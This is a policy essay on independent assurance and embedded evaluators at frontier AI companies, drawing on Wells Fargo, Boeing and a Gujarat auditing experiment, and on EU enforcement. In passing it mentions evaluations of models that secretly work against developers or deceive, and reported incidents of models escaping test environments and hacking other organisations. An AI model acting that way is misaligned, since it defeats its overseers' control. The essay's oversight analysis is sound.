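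On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

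Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the roughly $70 billion that Accenture earned in 2025. But Faculty is much smaller, and the people doing the evaluation could depend heavily on the contract. A board should therefore ask about the unit's income as well as the firm's.

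On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work on wider terms. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests can go wrong and who don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team of six has company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

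METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Anthropic can still require redactions to keep useful evidence from competitors, as it did in METR's October assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

An earlier exercise produced a different result. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. How much the public can see therefore depends on the subject. A company may let an evaluator discuss whether its agents misbehave but not how it trains them, even when the training matters more.

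Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its building also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

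The point about power is the strongest of the three. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR could respond only by saying so publicly. The social ties are a real concern but hard to remove, because the few people who can assess these models mostly know one another. METR could at least exclude reviewers who have a close friend or partner at Anthropic.

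### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. What the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Four organisations will each study a particular subject:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and selected researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
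| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, using its own software | General findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent findings, with possible redactions and delays |
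| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each team member. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

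The restriction on internal models is significant because these models might be more capable than anything on sale. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed to detect deception in a model that only staff use, it couldn't publish the result. But the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, which are more useful to the board than a public report that omits the most important ones. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

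Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Interviews are more restricted, because Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that if OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

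If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would therefore know about the conversation before an engineer could report that a team had skipped a test, and many engineers would keep quiet as a result.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

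Goodfire's work differs in that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contract work. It could make models safer, but Goodfire couldn't then give independent assurance on the improvements it helped design.

OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the Accord. The four projects cover important parts of the outside assessment the Accord calls for, mostly those concerning alignment and monitoring. None checks OpenAI's overall compliance with its safety framework, so the auditor the company has agreed to engage by the end of December will need a wider remit.

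### The four AI Assurance Levels

The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for comparing arrangements like these. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an outside audit can justify:

- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor sees some non-public information but has to take much of the company's account on trust.
- Levels 2 and 3 require progressively deeper access, and more checking of what the company says against independent evidence.
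- Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

The paper treats level 1 as a starting point for the industry and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels measure the strength of an audit, not the safety of the company, so a thorough level 3 audit could reveal that a company's controls are terrible.

Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit level 1, since the period is short and OpenAI chooses most of the evidence. Apollo's pilot and METR's work at OpenAI probably fall between levels 1 and 2. Apollo has four months and can test the models itself, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but both work within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire's project doesn't really belong on the scale, because its main purpose isn't to verify the company's claims for outsiders.

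METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to level 2. Its staff are there continuously and can compare what managers tell them with what they see in the company's own tools. But continuous access alone doesn't bring an arrangement near level 4. To rule out deception, METR would need a way to know that Anthropic had shown it every relevant model and record, and Anthropic controls the systems that hold them.

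Each rating applies only to the subjects the assessor examines. For example, METR might reach level 2 on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, while nobody outside the company has checked who can copy the model weights. A single company-wide level would hide such gaps, so a company should give a level for each subject and list the subjects that have none.

### What an outside assessor can and can't replace

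Outside assessors are most useful for judging whether a company's safety measures are adequate. Few internal auditors have the expertise to do this, but Apollo and METR do. They have also seen how several companies work, so they can tell a board when a test it considers thorough is weaker than a competitor's.

An outside assessor such as METR can also publish its findings, at least in outline. If it concludes that a company's monitoring is poor, customers and governments can find out, which gives management a reason to listen. An internal auditor who reaches the same conclusion can usually tell only the board.

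But an outside assessor usually agrees with the company on what it will check. If nobody asks Transluce to check whether staff completed every biological-weapons test, it won't, however good its work on deception. Someone who holds the assurance role inside the company, with a mandate from the board, can check any of the company's commitments, including those that managers would rather leave alone.

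An outside assessor may also leave before the company fixes the problems the assessor found. Suppose an assessor finds in January that a company's tests miss a common form of deception, and the assessor's pilot ends that month. The research team promises better tests by April. Someone then has to confirm that the new tests exist, that they also detect other forms of deception, and that staff ran them before the May release. With the assessor gone, that job falls to the internal holder.

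Employees also need someone they can approach at any time. METR's staff at Anthropic may come to fill part of that role because they work in the same offices. OpenAI's rules on approved employees make it almost impossible for Apollo to fill that role there.

The assessor and the internal holder should work together. The holder or the board committee should manage the assessor's contract, rather than the safety executive whose tests the assessor is examining. The holder can then help the assessor find the right logs and employees, and tell the directors about any access requests that managers refused.

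The holder should also read every assessor's unredacted report and enter its findings in the company's register. Otherwise, four assessors could each send a good report to a different research team, and the company's directors could never receive a list of what remains unfixed.

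## How designated roles fail, and the evidence on whether they help

Wells Fargo's chief auditor had a charter, an audit plan and direct access to a board committee. Boeing had hundreds of employees authorized to certify aircraft on the regulator's behalf. If someone had checked only whether these roles existed, both companies would have passed, yet both had disasters that the roles were supposed to help prevent.

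### Wells Fargo: the auditor who knew

Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, brought a case against the bank's chief auditor, David Julian, and Paul McLinko, who ran the audits of the retail bank. The *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) finds that both men knew about the problem by 2013. In October that year, Julian read a newspaper report about it and raised it with other executives. From 2014 to 2016, the bank's quarterly risk reports almost always listed sales conduct among its five highest risks.

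Yet in those three years no audit tested for the misconduct in the bank's 6,000 or so branches, where it was happening. The auditors looked at telephone and online sales instead. They planned one audit of account opening in branches that would have covered sales practices, but in October 2015 McLinko approved dropping that part. Reports to the board's audit committee in November and the following February still gave the focus as "account-opening and sales practices". Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016. Later reports mentioned only account opening, with no note to the directors that sales practices had been dropped.

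In May 2015, shortly after Los Angeles sued the bank, Julian told the board's risk committee that audits had found nothing systemic. In October his own department judged that the bank's management of sales practices needed improvement, but it did not share that judgement. The board did not see a "weak" rating until May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

McLinko had also grown close to the managers he audited. He wanted them to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor, accepted their edits to a draft audit report, and promised them no surprises in the reports to the board.

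Julian argued that he had raised the issue and that the directors were already hearing about it from others, so more warnings would have been too repetitive. The OCC replied that nobody would have an enforceable duty to speak up if each person could point to someone else who already knew. An auditor at an AI company could easily make the same mistake with a weakness that the safety team discusses every week.

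A director could have spotted the gap by comparing the list of top risks with the audit plan and asking which audit tested each risk where it arose. At an AI company that ranks help with biological weapons as its highest risk, a director should ask which audit covers the tests for that risk and whether anyone has narrowed the audit since the board approved it.

In January 2025, the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Three months later it settled for $100,000 and $50,000, along with orders restricting their conduct. The settlements ended their appeal (OCC, 2025), so no appeals court ruled on the OCC's account. Texas Ally's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* reports that both signed without admitting the allegations. The OCC's central point, that Julian's auditors had not tested for this activity, is still hard to dispute, because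 he wrote in a September 2016 email that he would like to say they had, but "I don't think we did".

### Boeing: pressure on the people who sign

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, do certification work on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed the unit they belong to. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee published them in its 2020 *Final Committee Report* on its investigation into two MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

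More than 520 members of the unit took part. Of the representatives who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those (about 31% of all the representatives who answered) had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles. Some of this pressure arises without threats, because a representative with too many documents to review will find it hard to look closely at any of them.

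The survey also found that 97% knew how to report undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised this figure at a 2019 hearing when a member of Congress asked about the 39%. But the two figures together show that a well-known reporting process had not prevented the pressure. An AI company would make the same mistake if it judged its assurance role by how many staff had completed training on it.

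The survey measured what people perceived, so it can't show how often anyone gave in to pressure. The report describes some decisions that favoured the company. In 2017 Boeing knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. An authorised representative agreed to Boeing's plan to leave the repair until 2020 and didn't tell the FAA. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, and the report doesn't establish that pressure led to the decision. In another case, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, though the survey figures are Boeing's own.

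The problem continued after the crashes. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020). In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of these, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a non-compliant 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

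Boeing's own survey showed the warning sign almost two years before the first crash. An AI company could likewise ask everyone who runs, checks or signs off its safety tests whether anyone has pressed them in the past year to change a result, skip a step or approve something early. The answers should go directly to the holder of the assurance role and the board, because the head of research may be the source of the pressure. With only five testers, a written survey wouldn't really be anonymous, so an outsider should interview them and report only the general pattern.

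### Cosmetic compliance

Some roles achieve little. In many areas, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has effective internal compliance structures. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that there is little evidence these structures reduce misconduct and that they may largely be window dressing.

When a legislature leaves a term such as "effective" vague, the people who put the law into practice have to decide what it means. Krawiec thinks earlier scholars underestimated how far companies and compliance professionals, including lawyers, can do this to suit themselves. Companies would favour things that are easy to show a court, such as a written policy, a hotline and a named officer. Professionals benefit too, since they sell the policies and fill the posts.

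The words "appropriate" and "or equivalent" leave similar gaps in the EU Code. The Code also presumes a company has allocated responsibility well enough if the right kinds of people hold the right posts, regardless of what they find.

One reply to Krawiec is that compliance may work even though the evidence doesn't show it. Misconduct is hard to count, and a good compliance team will uncover more of it, so a company's record may get worse even as its behaviour improves. This is a fair answer to anyone who concludes that compliance is useless, but it doesn't justify rewarding a company just for having a compliance structure, which is the practice Krawiec mainly criticises.

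Griffith, in *Agency, Authority, and Compliance*, would have government make and enforce the law but leave it entirely to companies to decide how to organise their compliance. A company would then have less reason to build a department for show. But this relies on the authorities noticing violations and punishing them afterwards. If a model helps someone build a weapon, punishment comes too late, and before that happens outsiders may have no way to tell that the company skipped its tests. For AI, it makes more sense to keep the required role and judge it by what it has found and changed.

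A budget too small for the work is good evidence that a role exists mainly on paper. If an audit plan needs 280 days of work and the board pays for 60, the auditors will have to leave most of the work undone or pretend they did it. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were also paid for less work than their audits required, and researchers measured how they responded.

### The Gujarat experiment

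Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. The gap suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

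The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
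- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in both groups.

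| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Readings that the re-checks placed in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra "compliant" readings in audits compared with re-checks, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, while the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the re-check readings did not. This rules out an innocent explanation for the cluster, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law required.

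The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the reformed factories, so the improvement came from the new incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme. The reform didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found.

Average pollution was also lower at the reformed factories than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

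This pattern makes sense given how the regulator behaved. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator usually threatened to close the factory or had its utilities cut off, but it rarely did either to factories just over the limit. The dirtiest factories, which were the ones that cleaned up, therefore had the most to fear from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

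### What carries over to AI

AI companies that hire outside auditors under the Accord choose and pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did. The experiment is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt reports even when the rules look strict. It doesn't show that AI auditors are as dishonest as the factories' auditors were. Evaluators such as METR publish under their own names and would lose a great deal if someone exposed a false report.

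Re-checks are the easiest part of the reform to copy. If an auditor reaches 50 conclusions and five are wrong, a second firm that redoes ten at random has about a 69% chance of catching at least one, by the same arithmetic as for sampling release decisions. The possibility of a re-check would also give the first auditor a reason to be careful. Re-checks work well for conclusions about logs, access lists and approvals, which a second firm can verify much as any competent laboratory can re-measure a factory's waste water. They work less well for judgments about whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability, because two experts may honestly disagree.

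Paying auditors from a central pool would also work for AI, if companies or governments set one up. Until then, a board can get part of the same effect with a fixed fee and a multi-year contract that only the independent directors can end.

Random assignment would be harder to use for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some have ties to particular companies. A company would also have to show its most sensitive secrets to an auditor it hadn't chosen. A regulator could instead approve a short list for each company, leaving out any firm with a conflict of interest, and choose the auditor from that list.

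A cluster of results just below the limit is also a warning sign, but a company that releases four models a year won't produce enough overall results to show one. Auditors can look at scores on individual tests instead. If many fall just under the company's danger limits, auditors should find out how often staff reran those tests, and rerun some themselves.

### Whether internal audit deters misconduct

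The Gujarat auditors were outsiders. Researchers studying internal auditors mostly have to compare companies that chose their own arrangements. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015), Matthew Ege used proprietary data to score the quality of companies' internal audit functions. Companies with higher scores were less likely to have management misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

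Better-run companies may both behave better and hire better auditors, which can make auditors look effective even when they aren't. In an invented example, 100 companies are well run, and 2% of them have a scandal each year. Another 100 are badly run, and 10% have one. Eighty of the well-run companies have strong auditors, but only 20 of the badly run ones do. Even if the auditors make no difference, 3.6% of the companies with strong auditors will have a scandal each year, compared with 8.4% of the others.

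- Strong auditors: (80 × 2% + 20 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 3.6% have a scandal
- Weak auditors: (20 × 2% + 80 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 8.4% have a scandal

Companies with weak auditors have more than twice as many scandals, even though the auditors had no effect. Ege's adjustments for board quality remove some of this problem, because a good board is one sign of a well-run company. They can't remove all of it, because nobody can fully measure how honest a company's managers are.

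A comparison could also err in the other direction and make good auditors look less useful than they are. Researchers can count only the misconduct that comes to light, and strong auditors may expose more of it.

The German survey of chief audit executives described earlier avoids part of the first problem by comparing units within the same company, but it measured perceived risk. Together, the two studies make it plausible that skilled auditors reduce misconduct, but they don't show by how much.

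The Gujarat experiment supports the firmer but narrower conclusion that changing who chooses, pays and checks an auditor can greatly change what the auditor reports.

### False comfort and blame

A weak assurance role may be worse than none, because a board with no auditor knows that nobody has checked and might ask more questions. A bank examiner testified that Julian's statement in May 2015 that there was "nothing systemic" gave Wells Fargo's directors a false "sense of comfort" and the impression that they needn't do more. It would have been more useful to tell them that his team had not tested this in the branches.

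But the same case shows a designated team identifying a problem. Wells Fargo's internal investigators counted the cases, reported that they were rising, and named sales pressure as a cause. In January 2013 their head told the auditors that sales integrity was the top concern. The bank had this information because it had assigned people to collect it. The failure came later, when those who received it didn't test the problem or press the board to act.

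The false comfort objection is therefore mainly a reason to change what the holder reports. Each report to the board should list the highest untested risks next to the conclusions about the tested ones. This doesn't help if the directors ignore the list. In Gujarat, honest reports changed the behaviour of factories that expected a penalty but had little effect on the rest. A company that has signed only the Accord has no regulator to penalise it, so it depends almost entirely on its directors to act on bad news.

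The other worry is that the person named to a role will take the blame for decisions made by more powerful people. Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Wells Fargo's retail bank, faced a $10 million penalty and a ban from banking. The OCC dropped both in a settlement later in 2025, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Russ Anderson denied the allegations and said the case had disrupted nine years of family life. The retired judge who heard it said bankers must be held accountable, and speculated that the OCC had expected to lose on appeal. Either account might reasonably deter a qualified person from taking an assurance role at an AI company.

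Still, the people who ran the business were penalized. The former chief executive agreed to pay $17.5 million, and the former head of the retail bank pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Junior staff had less protection than any of the executives, as the bank fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years.

A company can reduce the risk of scapegoating by dividing responsibility in writing before anything goes wrong, as UK financial firms do in their statements of responsibilities. The role holder should also keep a dated copy of every warning and of the board's reply. If a model later causes harm, those records will show whether the role holder kept quiet or the board chose not to act.

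## How a regulator can check that the role exists and works

Outsiders learned mostly after the damage was done how the checkers at Wells Fargo and Boeing had failed. To learn of such failures sooner, a regulator needs access to information inside the company and must be able to tell a working assurance role from one that exists only in name. In the EU, the AI Office has had much of the access it needs since 2 August 2026. Nobody has such access under the White House Accord, and US states have narrower powers than the AI Office.

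### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission has the power to enforce the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models and must entrust this work to the AI Office, under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a provider but can't enforce these obligations themselves.

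The Office can start by requesting documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* page covers the documentation that the AI Act already requires, plus any other information needed to assess whether a company complies. Each request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline. The Office could ask for the assurance holder's mandate, the audit plan, the register of findings, and the minutes of meetings where the board discussed them. The Act doesn't mention an assurance role, so the Office would have to explain why it needs these papers. That should be easy when the company is a signatory, because it has chosen to show compliance through the Code.

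If the documents aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation might reveal a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed, even though the holder of the assurance role had called those tests adequate. Before requesting access, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures". It could ask about assurance in that dialogue.

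None of these provisions mentions visiting a company's offices or interviewing its staff. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect a platform's premises and interview people who consent. The AI Office can ask to meet someone in an assurance role alone, but may have to rely on the company's cooperation.

The European Commission can also request changes from a company. Its *Article 93* page lists steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The page also lists measures to reduce a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. It doesn't list steps to comply with Article 55, the basis for the Code's rules on assurance.

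If nobody at a company holds the role, the Commission may not be able to simply request that the company appoint someone. It could request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The company could also offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which could then make them binding. An offer to appoint an independent holder by a certain date might qualify, if the Commission accepted that the appointment would help reduce the risk.

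A wider range of failures can lead to fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

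The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such limit. A company would therefore risk a large fine if it told the Office that the holder of the role had examined every release when the holder had examined only two. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

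### What signatories must keep, and what signing changes

The Code helps the Office by requiring signatories to keep evidence. Measure 10.1 lists technical documents, such as descriptions of model evaluations, and then sets a ten-year retention rule. A separate paragraph covers the key decisions in a company's risk management and has no retention period of its own. A board's decision to reject the holder's advice probably falls under that paragraph.

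Samwald and colleagues let signatories wait until the Office asks before compiling their records of these decisions. This saves work, but a company could write a tidy account of its decisions long after making them. The Office should ask for the original dated minutes and messages as well as the compiled records.

The Office can compare incident reports with the holder's work. Within 60 days of resolving a serious incident, a signatory must send a final report on the root cause and any safeguards that failed. If the signatory attributes the incident to a weakness in the test environment, the Office can ask whether the holder had ever examined that environment and, if so, what the board did about the result.

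According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the Office's enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code. During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the Office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, doesn't need an assurance role as the Code defines it, but it must show that its own arrangements meet the Act's systemic-risk requirements. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when setting a fine.

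The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office can accept that a company has filled every post in Measure 8.1 and still investigate whether it manages its risks properly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which is stronger than the Code's wording.

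### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also launched a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report that a documented assurance role isn't carried out in practice.

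Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*: how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they take outsiders' safety recommendations into account. A company can't answer the last question just by naming its evaluators.

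The Office also asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

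None of these reports mentions internal audit or the assurance role as a subject of the planned investigations. Stanciuc reports one possible ground for an investigation, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Governance could still come up, because an investigator who finds a poor risk assessment will probably ask who checked it and what the board was told.

The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research activities. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same question about models that escape from a test environment.

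Both companies signed the Code, whose recitals recognise that providers should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. That supports a regulator in asking whether the people holding the assurance role at each company examined the test environments. But the Commission says the Code can't extend the Act's obligations, so signing it doesn't settle the dispute over research.

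### Enforcement of the Accord and US state laws

The Accord does not name an enforcer or a penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing event, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

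The administration's AI task force, which agreed the December deadlines with the companies, has senior members, including its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. But Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary. A company with no checking team on 1 January 2027 would face bad publicity and perhaps a difficult meeting at the White House. If it had told customers that it had such a team, US law on deceptive business practices might apply, but the offence would be the false statement rather than the lack of a team.

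Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Under the agreed version of New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so already has staff who know how to examine an audit function.

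| Instrument | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | When a missing or weak assurance role could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with the EU Code | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | As evidence that the company doesn't manage systemic risk properly |
| White House Accord | None | None | Only through publicity and political pressure |
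| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | If the company's published framework promises the role |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million | If the company's published framework promises the role |

SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework. If a framework promises that a chief audit executive will report to the board every quarter, and the executive reports only once in a year, the attorney general would have a case. That case would be much weaker if the framework promised only "appropriate internal oversight". The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely about the role, and a regulator should respond to vague wording by asking more questions.

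### Four tests of the role

A regulator with access to a company can test whether the role exists, whether it is well designed, whether it operates, and whether it has any effect. This order makes sense because the evidence gets harder to collect with each test, and failing one test usually makes the next pointless.

| Test | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The role exists | Board minute of the appointment, charter, budget | The company appointed the holder a week after the regulator's letter arrived |
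| Its design is sound | Reporting line, employment contract, pay terms, list of other duties | The holder's name appears among the people who approved a release |
| It operates | Audit plans, working papers, minutes, interviews | The reports are polished, but nobody can produce the evidence behind them |
| It has an effect | Register of findings, proof of repairs, records of changed decisions | Managers always accept the findings and rarely fix anything |

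The budget is the most useful document for showing that the role exists. A company can write a charter without spending anything on the role, but if it has paid for 280 days of audit work, at least some of that work has probably been done. The regulator can also ask a few engineers who checks the company's safety commitments. If none of them knows, whoever holds the role probably hasn't requested many test logs.

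An organisation chart shows whom the holder formally reports to. To test the design properly, the regulator should also find out who wrote the holder's last performance review, who can cut the role's budget, and what job the holder did a year ago. For example, a holder who reports to the board but gets a yearly bonus from the head of research has a conflict of interest that the chart would not show.

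To check that the role works, the regulator can choose one major release and follow the holder's work on it from start to finish. The audit plan should show why the holder chose to examine that release. The working papers should contain the logs and interview notes behind each conclusion, and the minutes should show when the directors received the results. That date matters because a report that arrived the day after the launch would still meet many companies' written procedures.

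Interviews help fill gaps in the documents. The regulator can ask the holder what they wanted to examine last year but couldn't, and ask the head of research to describe their last disagreement with the holder. If the head of research can't remember one, the regulator should ask engineers lower in the organization the same question, since they may remember a disagreement that never made it into a report.

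It is hardest to establish whether the role has any effect. The regulator can test repairs itself, as the holder should. It can also look for decisions that changed after the holder raised a concern, such as a delayed launch, a repeated test or a larger security budget. Dated drafts and messages can show whether managers had already planned the change.

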